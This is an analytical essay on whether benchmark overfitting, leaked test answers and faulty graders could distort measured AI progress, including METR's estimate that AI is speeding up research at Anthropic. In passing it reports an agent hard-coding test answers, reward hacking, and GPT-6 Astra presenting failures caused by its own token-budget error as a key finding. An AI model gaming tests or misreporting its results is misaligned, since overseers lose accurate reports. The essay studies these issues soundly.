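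*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the public and private parts of the test data in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little sign of overfitting, and the effects among top submissions were typically below one percentage point. In a speech-recognition competition, the best tenth of submissions scored about a point higher on the private part, even though the competition drew 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public test recordings. In theory, that much reuse could have made the public scores meaningless. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the best tenth scored about a point lower on the private part.

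Five of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that they had not split the data randomly. The other four had very little independent data, such as a public test of 90 examples or recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

More sensitive tests did show some overfitting. In three of the four largest competitions, the gaps tended to be bigger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. However, the test treats submissions as independent, although many competitors used the same software. While a one-point error hardly matters when submissions differ by 20 points, it matters a great deal in a loop that advances in tiny steps, as AIDE² did.

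### Does accuracy survive a change of conditions?

A useful system also has to work in conditions its test doesn't cover. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on data like their training data and on data that differed from it. In one task, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classified images from 2016 to 2018, and each model's score was its accuracy in the region where it did worst. On a probit scale (based on the normal curve), a straight line relating accuracy on the older images to accuracy on the newer ones explained 98% of the variation. For new versions of CIFAR-10, such a line explained more than 99%.

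A close fit means that one score predicts the other, but gains may still not carry over in full. The fit would be just as close if each one-point gain on the benchmark brought only half a point under the new conditions. The correlations therefore support using benchmarks to rank models but don't show how much of each gain is lost.

The pattern also has exceptions. For animal photographs from cameras in new locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. The worst case was tumour detection in tissue samples, where models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored between 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models apparently relied on features that did not carry over. A gate that tested models only on samples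 from familiar hospitals could not have identified which ones would fail at the new hospital.

Accuracy in new conditions can even fall as accuracy in familiar ones rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrongly labelled data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this. A model has to use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and relying on those features makes it less accurate in new conditions. This corresponds to a negative ρ in the small model.

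### Why did the worst case not happen?

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that using a test repeatedly "on the face of it" invalidates its statistical guarantees. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this has done so little harm.

Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community behaves like the Ladder, a leaderboard method that reports a score only when it clearly beats the record. Researchers build on new records and ignore most failed attempts, so the field learns little about the particular test pictures.

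They also point out that image researchers had only a limited range of models to choose from. Nearly everyone trained a network on the same training pictures with similar methods, and nobody would submit one that failed on them. Few networks produced this way would do well on the test pictures but badly on other pictures.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes a related reason. If a thousand models make mostly the same mistakes, trying all of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Recht and colleagues found that many CIFAR-10 models shared errors. Tests with many categories are also harder to overfit, because a score reveals less about which answers were right.

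*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts a number on the idea of a limited range. It measures how much information an expert would need to rebuild a model if the expert had fallen asleep just before the test was created. If the expert would need 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, then at most about 2^1000 designs have a description that short. By a standard bound, any of these designs is very unlikely to score more than about 8 points above its true accuracy on a test of 50,000 pictures, however many of them people try. The bound is useful, though it is far above what Kaggle's data showed.

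The image experiments can't show which reason matters most, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. That makes the result hard to apply to a self-improvement loop, which may meet some of these conditions and not others.

### When the answers are on the internet

Researchers did not train the ImageNet models on the test pictures, but language models learn from text collected across the internet, where people post test questions and their answers. A model that remembers an answer scores a point without being able to solve the problem, even if nobody selected the model for its score. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were deeply surprised that overfitting had not been the main problem with the older benchmarks. It recommends testing today's systems in competitions, because organisers can keep the test data private until the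 entries are in.

Another way to detect leaked answers is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 school maths problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Scores fell most consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little. Models more likely to reproduce the original questions tended to lose more, but this explained only part of the difference between models.

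LiveCodeBench, a test that keeps adding programming problems from new contests, found a larger effect in the same year. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published from September 2023 on than on earlier ones, while the scores of OpenAI's models stayed fairly steady.

These results come from models more than two years old, and school maths is now too easy for the best systems. The results suggest that leaks distort rankings between companies more than they distort the measured progress of a single company. If one family of models gains 8 false points and another gains none, their order may be wrong, but a family that gains the same 8 points in every generation still shows the right trend. The trend is wrong only if the leak grows or the company increasingly trains its models for the test.

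Faulty tests can also hide progress. OpenAI found that some benchmarks built from real software projects contain tests that can reject correct solutions, because a programmer wrote each one to check a particular fix. A model that passes such a test may have guessed well or seen the original fix during training. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had just reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

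### Would a maintainer accept the code?

New questions show whether a skill extends beyond one set of items, but the answers may still be of little practical use. METR examined this in 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the coding benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed each model's result as a percentage of that rate.

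The project's maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of these changes broke other code or didn't fix the fault, and others worked but were badly written. On average, the automatic grader's scores were 24 percentage points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions.

The benchmark was therefore badly wrong about the level, but it is much less clear whether it was wrong about the trend. The merge rate rose from older models to newer ones, though by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic score. The standard error on that difference is 5.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain all of it. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the merge rate appeared to rise faster than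 the automatic score.

If the gap really is widening, drift that only slows progress can explain it, because the merge rate is still rising. If drift were to stop progress, that rise would have to level off, and five models released over little more than a year can't show whether it will. The reasons for rejection have shifted in a mildly encouraging way. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of code changes accepted hardly moved, but many changes that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

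METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the change after a review. A loop could add a code-quality reviewer to its gate. That would be a refresh, but the reviewer would then be a new proxy.

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Epoch scored each model by the share of requirements its work met, using the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

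A score of 65% still means that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work, which makes usefulness hard to extrapolate. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, the model almost never completes the whole task. It succeeds about once in 50 attempts at 82%, about once in three at 95%, and about four times in five at 99%. The number of completed tasks would hardly increase for a long time and then rise quickly, even though the model's ability had improved throughout. A widening gap between test scores and finished work can therefore be temporary. Epoch has already removed one chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt.

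The November round is a better test of rankings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two newest leaders met the employee standard on any task. The two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the round was about as large as October's, that 17-point gap is equivalent to the difference between complete failure and complete success on two tasks.

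Two rounds are very little evidence of a trend, and the tasks may have changed between them. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 points on the index for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then reached 174. Both companies' models gained around 10 points on the index, but only Anthropic's improved on Epoch's tasks. At face value, progress on the index carried over well to the tasks for Anthropic and not at all for the other company. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, later averages will also understate progress.

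A different set of work tasks reversed the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering, and Fable 5.2 was "smart but expensive". A ranking by real work therefore depends on which tasks are chosen. Recht and colleagues found stable rankings across models whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, but two leading models with similar scores are much harder to rank. A gate usually involves this harder comparison, because the two versions being compared are nearly identical.

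### What changes when people leave the loop?

The older benchmarks lasted partly because image researchers used them to choose among networks trained in similar ways. An automatic loop may use benchmarks differently. A coding agent can write any program, including one that stores the answers, as the worst C compiler in SpecBench did. The argument that benchmarks hold up because they compare a limited range of models then fails, unless the gate keeps its test data hidden or restricts what the agent may change.

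An agent may also learn more from each attempt than a human research community did. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read detailed logs of their own benchmark runs, not just a score. A loop can also make attempts much faster than people can. The most popular Kaggle competition that Roelofs and colleagues studied in detail received 35,247 submissions from human competitors. With enough computers, a loop could generate as many in days, before anyone thought of building a new test.

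People also judge methods by standards that the benchmark score doesn't measure. A researcher might abandon a trick that seems unlikely to work elsewhere, and other groups try a published method on their own problems and drop it if it fails. Methods are therefore continually tested on new problems, which doesn't happen in a closed loop.

Automation also has advantages. A program can enforce a rule such as the Ladder without exception, withhold private scores, and return to an earlier version when a person might be too embarrassed to do so. Human researchers rarely had such strict controls. If all proposals come from one language model, they may also be even more alike than human designs, which would leave fewer independent chances to overfit.

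The closest historical example of a closed loop is hyperparameter optimisation, in which a program adjusts a model's settings and keeps whichever score best on validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed large collections of such searches. It counts a search as overtuned if the final choice does worse on an outside test than a setting the search had chosen earlier. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and most of the rest showed only a little. But in about a tenth of the searches, the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. These programs could only adjust the settings of a fixed model and could not tamper with the test.

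An AI doing research can also make mistakes in the measurement itself. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In Hong's November round, models also preferred their own work to better work by people. Human graders caught these errors, but a loop that relied on the same model to run its experiments and judge the results could have built its next version on them.

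## Is AI research measurably speeding up, and could that measurement be drifting too?

Leading AI companies already use their current models for part of the work on the next ones, which is a self-improvement loop with people in it. If drift had capped this loop, each new model would be hardly any better at research than the last, and progress should have slowed. Measured progress at Anthropic has instead roughly doubled in speed. But the measurement relies heavily on benchmarks, so drift could account for part of the increase.

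### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

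METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

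The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this guess AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same number. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, and even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for this change, so if the index has drifted, their forecasts contain that error too.

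Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted material may therefore be stronger evidence than the index, but it would not have been conclusive.

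Anthropic's August risk report shows how much depends on judgement when the estimated speedup from AI is close to a factor of 2. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also described a true factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

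In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest pace that the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. A value of 2 falls in the middle of METR's interval, so the index alone cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

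### How could an index of benchmarks drift?

AECI combines internal and external benchmarks using item response theory, a method that can place models and tests on one scale, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. Not every model has to take every test. In a simple version of the method, a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

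The number a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With a = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 10 points stronger scores 73%. Because the index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, it can keep rising after the easy ones saturate.

Averaging across benchmarks also dilutes errors that affect only one of them. Suppose leaked answers lift the weaker model's score from 50% to 60%. On that benchmark alone, the model would seem 4 index points more capable than it is. The index currently rises by about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so 4 points would be seven weeks of false progress. If nine other benchmarks with equal weight have no leak, the error shrinks to about 0.4 points, or five days. Averaging doesn't help if the same training practice raises every score. A company that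 trains its models on thousands of short, automatically graded tasks might improve their scores on such tasks in every benchmark, whether or not they improved as much at research.

Even then, drift inflates the measured *acceleration* only if it is getting worse. If 80% of each measured gain was real before October 2025 (an illustrative figure) and 80% is real now, the real pace has risen 1.9-fold, the same as the measured pace. For the entire speed-up to be an illusion, the real share would have to have fallen to 42%. The table gives the same calculation for METR's other estimates.

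| Estimate | Measured speed-up | Real share today if the whole speed-up is drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 73% |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 57% |
| Bottom of the main interval | 1.5 | 53% |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 42% |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 28% |

A drop from 80% to 42% in about a year would be steep but conceivable. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, the share of extra coding that led to extra releases fell by about 40% between autocomplete and agents, though mainly because of human work that had not sped up. Drift seems more likely to explain some of Anthropic's acceleration than all of it. At the low end of METR's range, however, even mild drift would be enough to explain all of it.

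### Why 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for everyone?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In that case, other companies' earlier scores would have made the industry's progress look faster than it was, and 1.4 would underestimate the real acceleration.

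The second reading is a claim about drift. If progress since October 2025 has been equally fast in both calculations, the industry's earlier pace must have been about 36% faster than Anthropic's, and this reading attributes the difference to tuning. The figure of 1.9 holds on this reading if the same kind of index overrates everyone else. The reading has a little outside support, since Claude Fable 5.2 did far better on Epoch AI's own work than an OpenAI model with about the same index score, but the OpenAI model did better on the GDPx tasks.

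A third explanation, which requires neither drift nor faulty early figures, is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. In a comment on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

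That would explain the gap. METR's earlier period starts in March 2024, so the industry's "old" pace would already include the reasoning boom, and Anthropic's would not. The same explanation would also weaken the case that AI is behind the acceleration, because nobody credits the weak coding agents of 2024 with OpenAI's speed-up. METR's view that other factors influenced the change in late 2025 is consistent with this. But one year of data cannot distinguish between a single boost from a new training method, which should wear off or level out, and a self-reinforcing loop, which should keep accelerating.

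The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Claude Opus, and a larger model can raise the index once without any change in the speed of research. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, looking only at public models, you can argue that this is all that happened. Scores from unreleased models are evidence against that explanation, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Both readings include some acceleration, but the evidence for the larger figure comes partly from models that nobody outside the company can test.

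### Do longer tasks show the same thing?

METR's second measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The evaluators estimate each model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

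In their 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, as they did on the original plot, where task length doubled every four months.

METR changed the test and the gains continued, which supports the case for real progress. A model that had merely overfitted the old tasks should have done badly on the new ones. The continued gains don't confirm the factor of 1.9, though, because doubling can continue at a constant pace, and the plot covers public models from many companies.

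The trend is also more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. If METR's testers were systematically fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A constant error again cancels out of the growth rate. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would create a bias that grows with difficulty.

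Equal doublings of the time horizon may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models are well past the easier range. If anything, a steady doubling time across both ranges would hide some acceleration.

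### What happens when nobody can check the answer?

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most are scored automatically. The evaluators search for reward hacking with programs and by hand, which should catch the crudest false gains. But METR also found that results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work. The models are improving there too, though METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Newsroom America suggests this is because reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and maths, is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

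Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the faculty at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work, Newsroom America reports. Weak results on a new kind of task show how well models perform on it today, but not how fast they will improve.

OpenAI and Google have both released data on how well their models handle work inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these results with horizons estimated from the Epoch index. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times as long as the internal horizon for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the index implies a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal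 figure, so the internal figure would be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

Drift would produce a widening gap, but this one is hard to interpret. The 26.7 hours come from converting index scores into task lengths, and that conversion could be badly off. Real assignments may also include some that nobody could complete. If 15% of them are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which alone can make its horizon look very short. Naam's addendum discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies that published data. The internal horizon did grow, which so far fits drift slowing the loop rather than stopping it.

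### What can each side take from this?

Those who expect proxy drift to act as a tax, slowing the loop without stopping it, mainly argue that nothing has slowed down. Anthropic's index is rising faster than before, time horizons have kept growing on a collection with much longer tasks, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Any cap already holding real capability nearly constant would have to be consistent with these findings.

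Those who expect a cap can reply that the gains are concentrated in work that is easy to check. Epoch AI, which found an acceleration in 2024, also warned that tasks with less verifiable answers may not have sped up as much. People also still choose the research directions. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027, which implies that it doesn't lead it now. METR therefore measured a loop in which human researchers notice bad results, drop unpromising ideas and hear from customers. Reed's argument was about a loop without any of that, so an acceleration at Anthropic is hardly evidence against it.

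Drift can also get worse while real progress accelerates. If AI quadruples the amount of research but the useful share halves, real progress still doubles. The loss becomes visible only when the amount of research stops growing fast enough to make up for it. A year of acceleration is therefore strong evidence that drift has not already capped progress, but only weak evidence that it won't do so later.

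### Which measurements would separate the two?

Some of the easier measures are poor proxies. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In a July 2026 note, METR estimated from code output that AI made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. METR added that this estimate could be too high, because AI may write wordier code and may produce a lot of low-value code that people would never have bothered to write before.

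A randomised experiment avoids these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Running time is a grounded score, but the participants didn't choose the problem, and finishing one task 1.8 times as fast doesn't necessarily mean doing research 1.8 times as fast. Repeating the experiment with each new model, and with tasks where choosing what to work on is harder, would show whether the advantage keeps growing.

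Tasks written after a model's training could reveal leaks and overfitting if older models are tested on them too. Suppose three successive models gain 10, 15 and 20 points on the usual benchmarks. If they gain 8, 12 and 16 on the new tasks, a fifth of each gain was false but the acceleration is real. If they gain 8 each time, the whole acceleration was drift. The new tasks should also be of a different kind from the old ones, because a model trained for one style of question can do well on new questions in that style.

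Blind expert grading would extend the check to work that no program can score. Experts would judge the output of several generations together, without knowing which model produced what, so their standards could not shift from one release to the next. Detecting acceleration this way would take many tasks. If experts approve about half the work and each model does 100 separate tasks, the standard error on the gain from one model to the next is 7 points. Acceleration is a change in that gain, and the standard error on the change is 12 points. With 1,000 tasks per model it is still about 4, so a rise from 5 points per generation to 10 could easily be chance. Giving every model the same tasks would reduce the error, but the study would still cost far more than another round of benchmarks.

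Companies could also measure how much computing power they save when training the models they release. If a new method reaches the same quality with half the computing power, and the next halving takes six months instead of twelve, research has sped up. The result depends on how the company defines "the same quality". One candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But OpenAI's perplexity data have recently departed from their earlier trend while two broad capability indices have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Savings at equal perplexity could therefore suggest an acceleration that never reaches users. Savings at an equal standard of blindly graded work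 would be much better evidence. Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods and on computing power in each area of training, but outsiders can't do this calculation because of the redactions.
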